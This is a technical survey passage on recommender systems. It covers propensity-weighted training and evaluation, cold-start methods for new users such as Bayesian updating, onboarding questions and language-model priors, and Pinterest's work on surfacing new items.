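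On KuaiRec, every correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59. The best model on the nearly complete data had an NDCG@10 of 0.672. A model called Bias, which adds a video's average tendency to a user's average tendency and so ranks unseen videos in the same order for everyone, scored 0.654. The conventional test that agreed best with those data ranked the two models 35th and 44th, so a team that relied on it would have rejected both.

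Because Bias did well, a high score on KuaiRec is also poor evidence of personalisation. The inversion may be partly due to the set-up, since the conventional test ignored time order and some models treated watch ratios as ratings.

In the second dataset, 51 MovieLens users said how much they wanted to watch films that several algorithms had proposed. Here the correlations were mostly positive but weak, ranging from 0.17 to 0.29 for putting films of strong interest in the top ten. Parajuli and colleagues did not test propensity correction, so their results confirm the problem without showing that reweighting solves it.

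### Training with the same weights

The weights that correct an average can also correct a training objective. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied them to matrix factorisation, which describes each person and item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. Training normally minimises the prediction error over the observed ratings. They divided each observed rating's error by that rating's propensity, so that a rating the log was unlikely to contain counts for more, to make up for similar ratings that are missing.

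Clicks are harder, because a missing click is ambiguous. Saito and colleagues use the same kind of product as the position-based model, P(click) = θ × γ, with θ for exposure and γ for relevance. If L₁ is the model's loss when the item is relevant and L₀ its loss when it is not, each pair of user and item contributes

(Y/θ) × L₁ + (1 − Y/θ) × L₀,

where Y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Y/θ equals γ on average, so the expected total is the loss that training would minimise if relevance were known. A click on an item with θ = 0.25 counts as four positive examples and minus three negative ones. The formula takes θ as given, and the connectivity conditions described earlier limit how far clicks alone can reveal it.

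Saito and colleagues trained on Yahoo! R3 users' ordinary ratings, converted into clicks, and tested on the randomly chosen songs. Their clipped method achieved a DCG over the top five 20.4% higher than that of ExpoMF, a model that infers exposure without inverse weighting. Among the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best competitor by 11.8%. ExpoMF was better at choosing a single top song from that half, and they suggest this may be because their propensities ignored differences between users. They did not test the method on a live system.

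#### Weighted pairs

Raja and Vats apply the weights to a pairwise objective, which trains a model to score an item the person chose above one they did not. Each pair's loss is

−[π(a | x) / p] × log σ(score of chosen item − score of other item),

with σ as in the two-tower model. An added penalty discourages very large weights. On MovieLens data with simulated exposure, both weighted versions beat the unweighted one throughout training, and the penalty made the early stages more stable. The gains are hard to interpret because SNIPS, which relies on the same kind of weights, was also the judge. Nobody tested the method on live users.

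#### Whole sessions

A next-item model doesn't account for how a recommendation affects the rest of the session. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) train a music recommender on the total reward from each track to the end of the session. A like is worth 1 point and a complete listen 0.1, and each later step counts for 10% less than the one before.

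REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, makes choices more likely when high rewards follow them. Here, those rewards depended on the old system's next choices as well as the current one, but earlier work corrected only for the current choice. Matveev and colleagues take the ratio of the new recommender's probability of choosing a track to the old one's, multiply these ratios over up to ten consecutive tracks, and cap the product at 0.5. Because the cap is so low, the correction mostly reduces the influence of sequences that the new recommender would no longer produce.

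The propensities come from a clone of the old system, trained on the largest version of the Yandex music log. The result was compared with two supervised models that had the same architecture, data and computing budget. The table shows the estimated reward per session for the final week, when the old system's actual reward was 0.5855.

| Training method | Step-by-step IPS | Direct method | Doubly robust |
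|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next track | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Predict the next liked or fully played track | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE with multi-step correction | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1.2900 | 0.5315 | 0.6130 |

The corrected version scored higher on all three estimators. Without the correction, REINFORCE did worse than the better supervised model, so the gain depended on the weights. Correcting only the current choice gave a doubly robust estimate of 0.6250, and using 15 ratios gave 0.6295, slightly below the result with ten.

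The differences between the models are small relative to the likely error in the estimates. The IPS values are implausible, at more than twice what the old system earned. The next-track model imitates the old system and would earn 0.5855 if it did so perfectly, but its doubly robust estimate is 0.019 higher. That gap is larger than REINFORCE's lead of 0.012 over the better supervised model. This comparison with the old system is imperfect, because the simulated sessions always took each model's top track and the old system may not have. The response model also began as a copy of the clone that supplied the propensities, so the doubly robust estimate's two safeguards may share errors. Matveev and colleagues ran no live test and say that offline evaluation cannot fully replace one.

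#### Language-model recommenders

*Don't Let Bandit Feedback Pull Continual LLM-Recommender Updates Off Target* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a recommender that keeps learning from responses to its own choices. Its method, Anchored Bandit Policy Optimization, builds on a training method called GRPO. The language model proposes 16 recommendations for the same person, and training favours those with a reward above the group's average. If the model is rewarded only for repeating an item that someone clicked, it learns to copy the old system's successes.

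The new method replaces one of the 16 proposals with the item the old system showed, the "anchor". Training never raises or lowers the anchor's own probability. The anchor's reward only enters the group average:

average = (w × anchor's reward + sum of the other 15 rewards) / (w + 15).

Here w is the current model's probability of showing the item divided by the logging policy's, rescaled to average about 1 within each type of response. Suppose one proposal repeats a clicked item and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. In ordinary GRPO, that proposal is 3.9 standard deviations above average. With an anchor of weight 1, it is only 2.6 above, so copying gets less credit. For items without a response, the method softens the penalty by also rewarding proposals in which the model is confident, because users who didn't respond to an item may not have disliked it.

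The offline tests used simulated feedback on Amazon and MovieLens data. The old model picked one of 200 candidates with known probabilities, and a click occurred only if the pick was the person's actual next item. Applied to a recommender called Rec-R1, the method raised NDCG over the top five for Amazon fashion from 0.227 to 0.380, while the best competing update reached 0.284. On groceries and MovieLens, all three competing updates did worse than leaving Rec-R1 unchanged. Adding the propensity weight to the anchor improved results in most domains.

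Kim and colleagues also ran a live test on a production service from February to April 2026. The table gives the share of impressions that led to a click.

| Recommender | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular items | 3.06% | 3.47% | 3.30% |
| Conventional model, retrained periodically | 7.13% | 7.07% | 7.09% |
| Language model with ordinary GRPO updates | 3.63% | 4.53% | 4.20% |
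| Language model with anchored updates | 7.23% | 7.48% | 7.62% |

The February lead over the conventional model was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but the later leads were. The significance test treated impressions as independent, although many came from the same people, so it probably overstates the certainty. The service assigned users at random but gave the anchored version more than twice the conventional model's traffic. No group received anchored updates without the propensity weight, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but can't show what the weight contributed.

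### Does reweighting beat simpler models?

Some evidence supports practitioners' frequent objection that reweighted models lose to simpler ones. On Baidu's search logs, inverse weighting for position slightly reduced agreement with experts. In simulations by Saito and colleagues, the corrected model beat the uncorrected one at every level of exposure bias, but only by a little when the bias was severe and correction was most needed. A conventional model that engineers simply retrained performed about as well as the anchored language model for a month and clearly outperformed the GRPO version.

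The Yahoo! R3 result, however, is hard to dismiss, because the test songs were chosen at random and the method still performed best with crude propensities. The session-level experiment compared training with and without weights and kept everything else the same, but its evaluation also depended on estimated propensities. I have found no live test here that isolates the effect of the weights.

The objection therefore seems strongest when a team has to guess its propensities or relies on a few very large weights. A service that records its propensities and spreads its recommendations across many items has better reason to try the correction. It can train the same model with and without weights, then compare the two on random traffic that neither was trained on. The service's exploration policy sets how much random traffic to run and for which users.

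Replay needs about 7,500 matching impressions per version to distinguish click rates of 10% and 11%, if the gap must be twice its standard error. That takes about 600,000 random impressions with a pool of 80 items, and 57 million with KuaiRand's pool of 7,583. A smaller pool makes the test feasible, but the result then applies only to the items in that pool.

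## Recommending to new users

When someone first opens a service, a trained recommender has no history for them, so it ranks items using only the circumstances of the visit, such as the device, country or time of day. New users who arrive in the same circumstances therefore all get what suited the average past user, which is usually popular items.

After the first click, the model tends to make the opposite mistake. It has learned what usually follows each item, so one click on a football clip brings more football, even if the person clicked only because the clip was at the top of the page. (Someone who returns wanting something different has a history, but a misleading one, and needs other methods.)

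A team can look for both mistakes by measuring accuracy after zero, one, two and three interactions, which is a finer version of the breakdown by history length. Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, tested several methods by giving them 50 films for each person, three of which that person had chosen, and asking for the best ten. Random picks would find 20% of the three on average. A text-embedding model, which ranks items by how closely their descriptions match a description of the person, found 25% from age, gender and occupation. Given one film the person had liked, it found 47%. The gap is large, although that film may date from the same sitting as the three chosen films, which would make them easier to guess.

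Near-identical lists for people with different tastes are another sign that a recommender is missing their preferences. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2025) counted the different items across the top-ten lists of all users with short histories. Ranking by popularity produced only 12 to 15 different items in each of three catalogues of films, books and music, though each catalogue had more than 1,500.

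The team should also track how many new users leave after the first, second and third recommendations, because offline tests usually miss people who leave this early. Kusano and colleagues required at least three interactions per user, and Di Palma and colleagues first removed everyone with fewer than ten, so neither test includes anyone who left after one bad recommendation.

### What one recommendation can teach

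Suppose 30% of a video service's newcomers are documentary fans. Everyone clicks a headline clip half the time. Fans click a documentary 40% of the time, and other people 5%. The chance that a random newcomer clicks the documentary is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155. If they do, Bayes' rule gives

P(fan | click) = (0.3 × 0.40) / 0.155 = 0.77.

| Item shown | Expected clicks | Belief that the person is a fan, after a click | Belief after no click |
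|---|---|---|---|
| Headline clip | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Documentary | 0.155 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

A system that always shows the item most likely to be clicked will keep showing headlines forever. After a thousand headlines, its estimate of the probability that this user is a fan will still be 0.30, because fans and other users respond to headlines in the same way.

Keeping track of the belief also prevents the system from giving too much weight to one click. If a user is shown one documentary and clicks on it, the raw click rate is 100%, but the updated belief predicts a click on the next documentary with probability 0.77 × 0.40 + 0.23 × 0.05, or about 0.32.

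Whether the service should show a newcomer a documentary to learn their tastes depends on what it wants to maximize. If only clicks count, it should never show the documentary, since even a known fan clicks headlines more often (50% against 40%). If surveys show that people value a clicked documentary twice as much as a clicked headline, showing the documentary has an expected value of 0.31 for a random newcomer and 0.64 for someone who has just clicked one, compared with 0.50 for a headline. Showing it first therefore loses 0.19 on that recommendation. With probability 0.155, the newcomer clicks and the service gains 0.14 on every later recommendation. That averages 0.022 per recommendation, so the test makes up for the initial loss within nine further recommendations, but not if the newcomer leaves after three.

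### When a bad guess ends the visit

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, build departure into the problem. Their recommender knows what share of users belongs to each type and how often each type likes each category of content, but nothing about the individual. Each like earns one point and the visit continues. The first dislike ends it. After a like for category k, the belief changes by the same rule as above:

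new belief in type m = old belief in m × P(m likes k) / P(a random user likes k).

If the system keeps showing a category that users of a given type like with probability P, each of them gives P/(1 − P) likes on average before leaving.

In one example, users divide equally into two types. The first type likes category A 95% of the time and category B 79% of the time, while the second likes A 10% of the time and B 81% of the time. A short-sighted system, which always shows the category the user is most likely to like next, starts with B because its chance of a like is 80%, against 52.5% for A. Each like for B barely changes the system's estimate of the user's type, so it never switches to A and averages 4.01 likes per visit. Always showing A averages 9.55.

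The policy with the higher average does much worse with people of the second type, who give about 0.1 likes instead of 4.3. Under that policy, nearly half of all newcomers leave after the first recommendation, compared with a fifth under the short-sighted policy. A service that wants to keep a broad audience could reasonably reject the policy with the higher average.

Another of their examples has three types, and the short-sighted system settles on the wrong one.

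| | Type 1 (17% of users) | Type 2 (45%) | Type 3 (38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes category 1 | 86% | 46% | 69% |
| Likes category 2 | 10% | 55% | 86% |
| Likes category 3 | 51% | 14% | 89% |

Category 1 has the best chance of an immediate like, at 61%. Each like raises the estimated probability that the user is type 1, so the system keeps showing category 1 and ends up serving the smallest group. The estimate is correct for the users who remain, but the system has driven away many type 3 users, who would have stayed longest if shown category 3. Repeating category 1 earns about 2.3 likes per visit, compared with about 3.3 for repeating category 3.

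Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the short-sighted policy can be worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor. They also prove that, in a broad class of cases, the best policy eventually stops experimenting and stays with one category. In their simulations, uncertainty about the person's type fell roughly geometrically, so the first few choices mattered most.

These results come from theory, simulation and a model fitted to MovieLens ratings, not from live users. The model assumes that the service already knows the tastes of every type of user and that users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. If users tolerate a few poor recommendations, the system can learn from a dislike and recommend something different, so testing is less risky than in these examples.

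### Asking the newcomer

All the common remedies try to improve the starting belief, but they need different things.

| Remedy | What the service needs beforehand | What the newcomer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding questions | Answers from earlier people | A few answers |
| Transfer from earlier cohorts | Past responses to the same items | Nothing, or basic details |
| Learned initialisation | Many past users' histories | The first few responses |
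| Language-model prior | A description of the choice | Nothing, or basic details |

A recommender can learn more about a new user from a good question than from a recommendation. Suppose the video service asks newcomers whether they like documentaries, and 90% of fans and 10% of other people say yes. A yes raises the estimated probability that a newcomer is a fan from 0.30 to 0.79, about as much as a click on a documentary does. A no lowers it to 0.05, whereas an ignored documentary lowers it only to 0.21. The advantage shrinks if people answer according to how they would like to see themselves.

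The next question to a new user should depend on their last answer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system first learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks each new user the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty, updates its estimate of their preferences, and predicts the ones it did not ask about. For instance, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions.

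Bose and colleagues tested this on preferences about a chatbot's answers to medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. Each person cared about only two to four of the 15 criteria, and the system could ask five questions. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the person, the method scored 77 to 87. A baseline that asked no questions and assumed everyone has average preferences scored 72 to 82.

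The gain from asking was therefore only 4 to 6 points. Most of it came from knowing how preferences correlate, since adaptive questions did about as well after five turns as random ones did after six. Asking poor questions was worse than asking none, as a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 55 on the commonsense problems, while the average profile scored 72. All the users were simulated, so the tests could not show how many real people would abandon a questionnaire or answer it carelessly.

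### Learning from earlier cohorts

Some services receive newcomers in waves, such as each year's students. Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, use one wave to prepare for the next:

1. From past responses, form groups of similar items and groups of similar users.
2. Estimate how likely a newcomer is to belong to each user group, given basic details such as their university faculty.
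3. Average the groups' success rates, using those probabilities as weights, to get a starting rate μ for each group of items.
4. After each session, update both the group probabilities and the person's own rates.

The starting rate counts as a fixed number of imaginary responses, κ. In its simplest form, the estimate after s successes and f failures is

(κμ + s) / (κ + s + f).

With κ = 10 and μ = 0.6, a person who succeeds on 2 of the first 10 items has an estimated success rate of (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. The system chooses items by Thompson sampling, which draws a success rate for each group of items from its current probability distribution and picks the group with the highest draw.

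In a simulation where the old cohort resembled the new one fairly well, this method had a success rate of 0.622 over the first five sessions, compared with 0.576 for the same kind of learner without history. When Lebedeva and colleagues made the old cohort uninformative, history still slightly improved the average early result, but the worst-served users did worse. Their shortfall from the best possible result, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 12 successes over 250 items. It shrank by about 20 when the cohorts matched perfectly.

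A more realistic simulation based the starting beliefs on 2024 records from a university quiz and the simulated users' abilities on 2025 records. The early success rate rose from 0.584 to 0.597. This was a favourable test because the groups' results were almost the same in both years (correlation 0.985).

Lebedeva and colleagues also ran a 25-day trial with 713 registered participants, half of whom got random questions. The method did not affect participation, with 53.1% of its users starting at least one question, compared with 54.9% of those who got random questions. Among 52 people with enough answers, the share of correct answers rose 6 percentage points more with the method than with random questions from the first week to the last (p = 0.043). With a looser rule that kept 96 people, the difference fell to 3 points and was no longer significant.

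The trial provides little evidence about the head start itself, which should help most in the first week and so would not produce a rise afterwards. In addition, the target was correct answers, which a system can increase by choosing easier questions, regardless of what people prefer.

Learned initialisation, often called meta-learning, uses past users to adjust the model's starting parameters until a small update on each user's first few responses gives good predictions of the rest. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) lists this among the usual approaches for people without a profile. The starting parameters are a compromise between past users, so the approach has the same weakness as transfer when newcomers differ from them.

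### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

A new service has no earlier users to learn from, but a language model has learned a lot about how people choose. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ask a model for trade-offs in everyday units, such as how many francs a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. An answer of 30 francs means a minute is worth half a franc. The method turns such answers into a starting belief about a new user's preferences and updates it after each real choice the user makes.

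On seven datasets of travel, car, beer and credit-card choices, this method predicted first choices with accuracy 5 to 40 percentage points higher than an uninformed belief did. The 40-point figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the uninformed belief did worse than random guessing on that dataset. On three datasets, a single observed choice was enough to close the gap.

Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many surveyed people the language model's knowledge could replace. Measured by log-loss, a score that penalises confident errors, it could replace about 6 to 40. Measured by accuracy, it could replace at most about 6, except for beer, where it could replace about 65. A service that can survey 50 people would therefore usually do better to survey them. The language model's stated ranges were also far too narrow. In tests on one dataset, they had to be about 16 times wider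 before the system learned from real choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad range. All the data came from surveys and travel diaries, and no live recommender has used the method.

Asking a language model to rank items directly has given mixed results. Di Palma and colleagues found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more accurate than conventional recommenders for users with at most ten interactions. On MovieLens, GPT-4 had an NDCG@10 of 0.141, compared with 0.079 for the best conventional method. However, the reported averages imply that this test had only 13 users and that GPT-4 made 5 correct recommendations, compared with 3 for the conventional method. GPT-4 also tended to recommend popular films. In addition, Di Palma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a larger version of the dataset.

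In the tests by Kusano and colleagues, text-embedding models generally beat direct ranking by GPT-4.1, and they cost less to run on a large catalogue. These language models are old, and newer ones may rank better. Memorised test data would still be a problem, so a team should test on items and choices that no model could have seen in training.

### Demographic priors

Age and gender are easy to collect, but they often add little. In the film test, recommendations based on age, gender and occupation barely beat random picks. In the study by Arcanjo and colleagues, giving the language model details about the person raised first-choice accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. The largest gain, from 47% to 62%, was for trips in London. Those details included car ownership, a driving licence and the purpose of the trip, which bear directly on how someone travels.

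The effect can be uneven across groups of users, as a live test on a comics platform shows. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026), Lee, Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score how strongly each reader comment would attract men and women, then used the scores to choose which comments to show. With about 595,000 users per version, clicks rose by 1.48% over a version without such scores, which was not statistically significant. Clicks rose by 13.8% among males aged 17 or under, but no female age group showed a significant change. The scores also included a general rating of each comment's appeal, so the test can't isolate the effect of gender. The test involved new comments, whose readers were not necessarily new users.

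A demographic prior can be right about a group but wrong about many of its members. Suppose only 10% of an age group are documentary fans. After a fan from this group clicks one documentary, the estimated probability that they are a fan is 0.47, and the next documentary is worth 0.43, still less than a headline. The fan has to click two documentaries before the system ranks documentaries above headlines, whereas a newcomer of unknown age has to click only one. The system is also less likely to show the fan a first documentary, so the stereotype can persist untested.

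The simulation by Lebedeva and colleagues shows the same danger. People with the same basic details belonged to two types with opposite tastes. Methods that learned only from those details had a success rate of about 0.50 for the less common type. A method that started with no information about anyone reached 0.64, and the full method, which kept updating its estimate of each person's type, reached 0.65.

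Collecting demographic details also intrudes on users' privacy, which the service has to justify. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, a recommender can start from the shares of different types of user in the whole population, without a profile of the individual. Answers to onboarding questions are personal data too, but a question about documentaries is less intrusive than one about gender and probably more useful.

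A team that still wants to use a demographic prior should first compare the system's performance with and without it over each new user's first ten recommendations. It should report results separately for people whose tastes turn out to be unusual for their group. If the team keeps the prior, it should let new users see and correct the system's assumptions about them, and let them opt out.

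## Recommending new items

A service can ask new users what they like, but it can't find out how people respond to a new item until some of them have seen it. Until then, the recommender relies on a prediction, which is often too low. The error can persist because an item with a low score gets few impressions, and therefore few responses that could correct the score.

### Why models score new items too low

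Past clicks are among the best predictors of future clicks, so models depend heavily on them. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) reports that removing past bookings and other engagement features lowered the ranking model's NDCG by 4.5%. New listings have no such features, so the model gave each one a score close to the average for new listings and could not tell good ones from poor ones. NDCG was 6% lower for new listings than for established ones.

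Missing features do further damage if the system replaces them with a default value. If the service hasn't processed an item's image yet and fills in a zero for the image description, the model may treat that zero as a sign of a bad item.

Graph-based signals favour items that already have connections. On Pinterest, people save images and links, called Pins, to themed boards. One of its retrieval methods starts from a Pin and walks at random from Pin to board to Pin. The walk easily reaches a Pin saved to 500 boards but can't reach a product photo that nobody has saved.

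*Warmer for Less* (Ebrahimi, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Pinterest, among Pins that users engaged with, the model's scores were 8% to 14% lower for new Pins than for established ones. An accurate model would also give new Pins lower scores if people engaged with them less often, so this gap alone doesn't prove bias. To check for bias, a team has to compare predicted and actual engagement rates within each group.

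### Finding where new items disappear

Large recommenders choose items in stages. Corpus selection determines which items are eligible, retrieval picks perhaps a thousand candidates for a request, and ranking orders them. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has worked on all these stages since 2024. It covers the home feed, search and Related Pins (the recommendations below an opened Pin), which together account for 92% of impressions.

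For each stage, the diagnosis measures the share of input items that are new and little explored, and the chance that such an item reaches the top results. Two hypothetical services show why both numbers matter.

| | New items in the catalogue | New items after retrieval | New items in the top ten | Stage to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 10% | 10% | 1% | Ranking |
| Service B | 10% | 1% | 1% | Retrieval |

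Users of both services see the same small share of new items. In service A, a new candidate is about one-eleventh as likely as an established one to survive ranking. In service B, new and established candidates are equally likely to survive ranking, so the share is small because few candidates are new. A better ranking model would therefore have few new items to promote.

At one point, Related Pins resembled service A. Retrieval returned new Pins at about the same rate as established ones, but most of the new Pins then ranked too low to be shown. Search resembled service B, but the cause might instead have been that the catalogue held too few new Pins that matched people's queries. To check, the team retrieved far more new Pins than usual for a sample of queries and ran its relevance model on them. The team found enough relevant Pins to rule out a shortage, which confirmed that retrieval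 was the bottleneck.

### Deciding which new items to try

Pinterest can't afford to explore every upload, so it keeps a separate pool of promising new Pins. It selects those with the highest estimated engagement rate:

estimated rate = (aN + e) / (N + n).

Here a is the rate that a model predicts from the Pin's content and information outside Pinterest, and e is the number of engagements from n impressions. The prediction has the same weight as evidence from N impressions, so N plays the same role as κ in the formula for new users.

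Suppose a model predicts an engagement rate of 5% for Pin A and 2% for Pin B. After 20 impressions each, A has no engagements and B has two.

| N | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Preferred Pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | 7.3% | B |
| 100 | 4.2% | 3.3% | A |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 2.2% | A |

The result changes at N = 67. Two lucky clicks decide the result when N is small, while a poor prediction can distort the estimate for thousands of impressions when N is large. If B later gets 200 engagements from 2,000 impressions, its estimate is 9.6% with N = 100 but only 7.3% with N = 1,000.

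A team can choose N by checking how accurate past predictions were. If the true rates of items predicted at 2% follow a beta distribution, they typically differ from 2% by about 1.4 percentage points when N = 100 and about 0.4 when N = 1,000. The team can check which spread better matches the rates that older items with the same prediction eventually reached.

A Pin leaves the pool either when it "graduates", meaning it has enough positive engagements for its engagement rate to be predictable, or when the system retires it because even an optimistic estimate of that rate (an upper confidence bound) falls below a threshold.

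### Features that work without a history

Pinterest represents each Pin with embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Its older embeddings were trained on the graph of Pins and boards or on which Pins people engaged with together. The team added embeddings based only on images and text, which work equally well for a Pin that nobody has saved.

It also added semantic IDs, which are content-based code sequences like TIGER's that run from coarse to fine. In an example from *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an advertisement's first code stands for food, its first two codes together stand for pizza, and its third code adds the language. To produce the codes, the system compresses the content embedding, picks the nearest of 2,048 reference vectors, subtracts it, and repeats this on the remainder. The ranking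 model learns about every prefix of the sequence, so a new pizza advertisement benefits from what the model learned about earlier ones. With ordinary IDs, the new advertisement would start with untrained values or share those of an unrelated item.

In Meta's advertising data, semantic IDs reduced prediction error on items absent from training by 0.33% compared with a separate ID for each item, and by 0.41% compared with randomly shared IDs. The reductions over all items were 0.03% and 0.05%, and predictions for the most popular items did not improve. Meta treats an offline change of more than 0.02% as significant.

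Content can't replace everything a model learns about individual items. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023), a study of Google's video ranking, found that simply replacing item IDs with content embeddings could lower quality, because the model lost its ability to memorise. Semantic IDs maintained overall quality and improved results for new and rarely watched videos.

They work much less well in generative recommenders, which have to produce an item's codes one at a time. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026) reports that, in a test on Amazon's Beauty data, TIGER never placed the correct new item in its top 20, even when all of the item's codes had occurred in training. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* attributes such failures partly to how these models choose codes. Once a model follows a sequence that was common in training, it is unlikely to reach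 an unfamiliar item. Using a smaller set of codes helped new items but reduced accuracy on established ones.

#### Filling gaps and hiding histories

When a Pin's embedding isn't ready, Pinterest fills in each value with a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to the whole catalogue. These values contain no information about the Pin, but they stop the model from ranking it lower because its embedding is missing.

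The team also hides past engagement features at random during training, a technique called dropout, so the model has to learn from content too. Hiding each feature independently worked better than hiding them all at once. Hiding the user's own history did not help.

A drawback of dropout is that it makes the model rely less on history even for items whose history is informative. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a version of it on Related Pins, the share of cases in which a user saved one of the top three recommendations fell by 1.02% for new Pins and 0.28% for all Pins. Gudmundsson and colleagues report better results but no separate figure for dropout, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Their model also combines each Pin's age with its content and engagement, so that it can rely more on history as the history grows.

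### Calibrating new and established items separately

Calibration adjusts a model's scores to match the actual frequency of clicks or saves. A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about new items, as in this hypothetical log.

| Items | Share of impressions | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| New | 10% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
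| All | 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The model predicts almost a quarter too few clicks on new items, but an overall adjustment would change nothing. Pinterest therefore gives its calibration model the content type as an input, which in this example would raise the prediction for new items to 4.0%. That figure is based only on new items that the old system showed, and those it didn't show may do better or worse.

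Ebrahimi and colleagues instead added a training penalty proportional to the squared difference between the average scores of new and established Pins. Among Pins that users clicked to enlarge, the penalty cut the score gap from 13.65% to 0.53%. In a live test with about 12 million users per group, such clicks on new Pins rose by 4.07% and saves by 7.88%.

The penalty pushes the averages together even if people like new items less. In the table, it would push the prediction for new items towards 5%, when the correct value is 4%. This may be why a strong penalty made results less relevant in Pinterest's search, where the team had to use it much more cautiously.

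Ebrahimi and colleagues combined the penalty with a direct path from content features to the final prediction and with extra training examples made by blending pairs of real ones. Together, the three changes raised clicks and saves on new Pins by almost 10% without reducing overall engagement. They made the model about 5% larger.

### What Pinterest's changes achieved

The table groups PinEqualizer's successful launches on Related Pins and adds up their gains. "Under-explored" Pins are those that have neither graduated nor proved unengaging.

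| Component | Engagement with all new Pins | Engagement with under-explored Pins |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pool of new Pins | +7.75% | +16.92% |
| Graph walks that favour unexplored Pins | +3.91% | +3.71% |
| Better features for retrieval | +2.48% | +3.97% |
| Better features for ranking | +5.57% | +18.52% |
| Retrieval model design | +5.95% | +5.52% |
| Ranking model design | +8.63% | +6.57% |
| Exploration bonus based on impression counts | +2.95% | +3.12% |
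| Bonus based on the model's uncertainty, compared with the count-based bonus | +5.83% | +5.32% |

The separate pool and the ranking features helped under-explored Pins most. But each row may combine several launches, so the 18.52% can't be credited to any single technique, such as semantic IDs or dropout.

The gains also do not add up across rows. The last column sums to about 64%, but a long-term experiment on Related Pins found a cumulative gain of 27%. The periods differ somewhat, and separate launches may have overlapping effects. Pins that graduate also drop out of the measure, which hides some of the benefit. The long-term gains were 37% on the home feed and 13% in search. All three long-term figures come from comparisons with users who did not receive the improvements, so they are better evidence of the combined effect than the sum of the launches.

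Other headline results compare 2025 with 2024. The number of Pins that graduated within 28 days rose by 41%, and the number of successful content providers, those whose share of engagement exceeded a threshold, rose by 99%. Neither comparison has a control group, so more uploads, more users or better material from merchants could also have raised the numbers.

#### The holdout of new content

Another Pinterest experiment measures the value of new content to users. One group, the holdout, sees only Pins created before the experiment began, while the other also sees new ones. The second group would otherwise have a larger catalogue, which is an advantage in itself. Su, Wang and colleagues found in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024) that randomly removing part of a video catalogue reduced the number of satisfied daily users. Pinterest therefore removes randomly chosen Pins from the second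 group's catalogue, equal in number to the new ones, so that the remaining difference between the groups reflects the catalogue's freshness, not its size.

In 2025, new content raised the number of shopping sessions by 18.5%. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that this was 5.3 times the gain in overall sessions in North America, which implies an overall gain of about 3.5%. They also report that the overall gain there was 24% larger than in 2024, which means it grew from roughly 2.8% to 3.5%. Outside North America, the gain grew by 49%.

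The holdout compares a catalogue that includes new Pins with one that doesn't. No group received new Pins without PinEqualizer, so the experiment shows that new content is valuable but not how much of the yearly growth came from better recommendations. Its metric, sessions with at least one positive action, doesn't measure satisfaction directly.

### Separate models and meta-learning

A service can also build a separate model just for new items instead of correcting an existing one. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at Google, which fills one reserved slot with new or little-watched content. Its retrieval model uses neither item IDs nor popularity. In a live comparison, leaving these out increased the time people spent on new content by 2.6% and the number of items with at least 1,000 impressions a day by 3.3%.

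A model without IDs is slow to use an item's first responses, so a second model, which retrains on the latest 15 minutes of data, handles some requests. It recommends items that already have some feedback. Used alone, the second model reached fewer new items than the first. Pinterest also built separate retrieval models but found them expensive to maintain. It later developed single models for both new and established items. These returned enough new Pins at a much lower cost.

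Using a content-only model alongside a conventional one protects accuracy on established items, which can suffer when a single model has to represent users' tastes entirely through content. *Keeping the Index Open* (2026) tested this approach by removing every interaction with 742 of 3,706 items from the training data. The content-only model scored 0.172 on those items, compared with 0.124 for the best cold-start method. Adding its scores to the conventional model's left accuracy on established items at the conventional model's level.

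Language models can also simulate how users would respond to a new item. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites a processing time of ten seconds per item for one such system. At that speed, processing a million new items one at a time would take 116 days.

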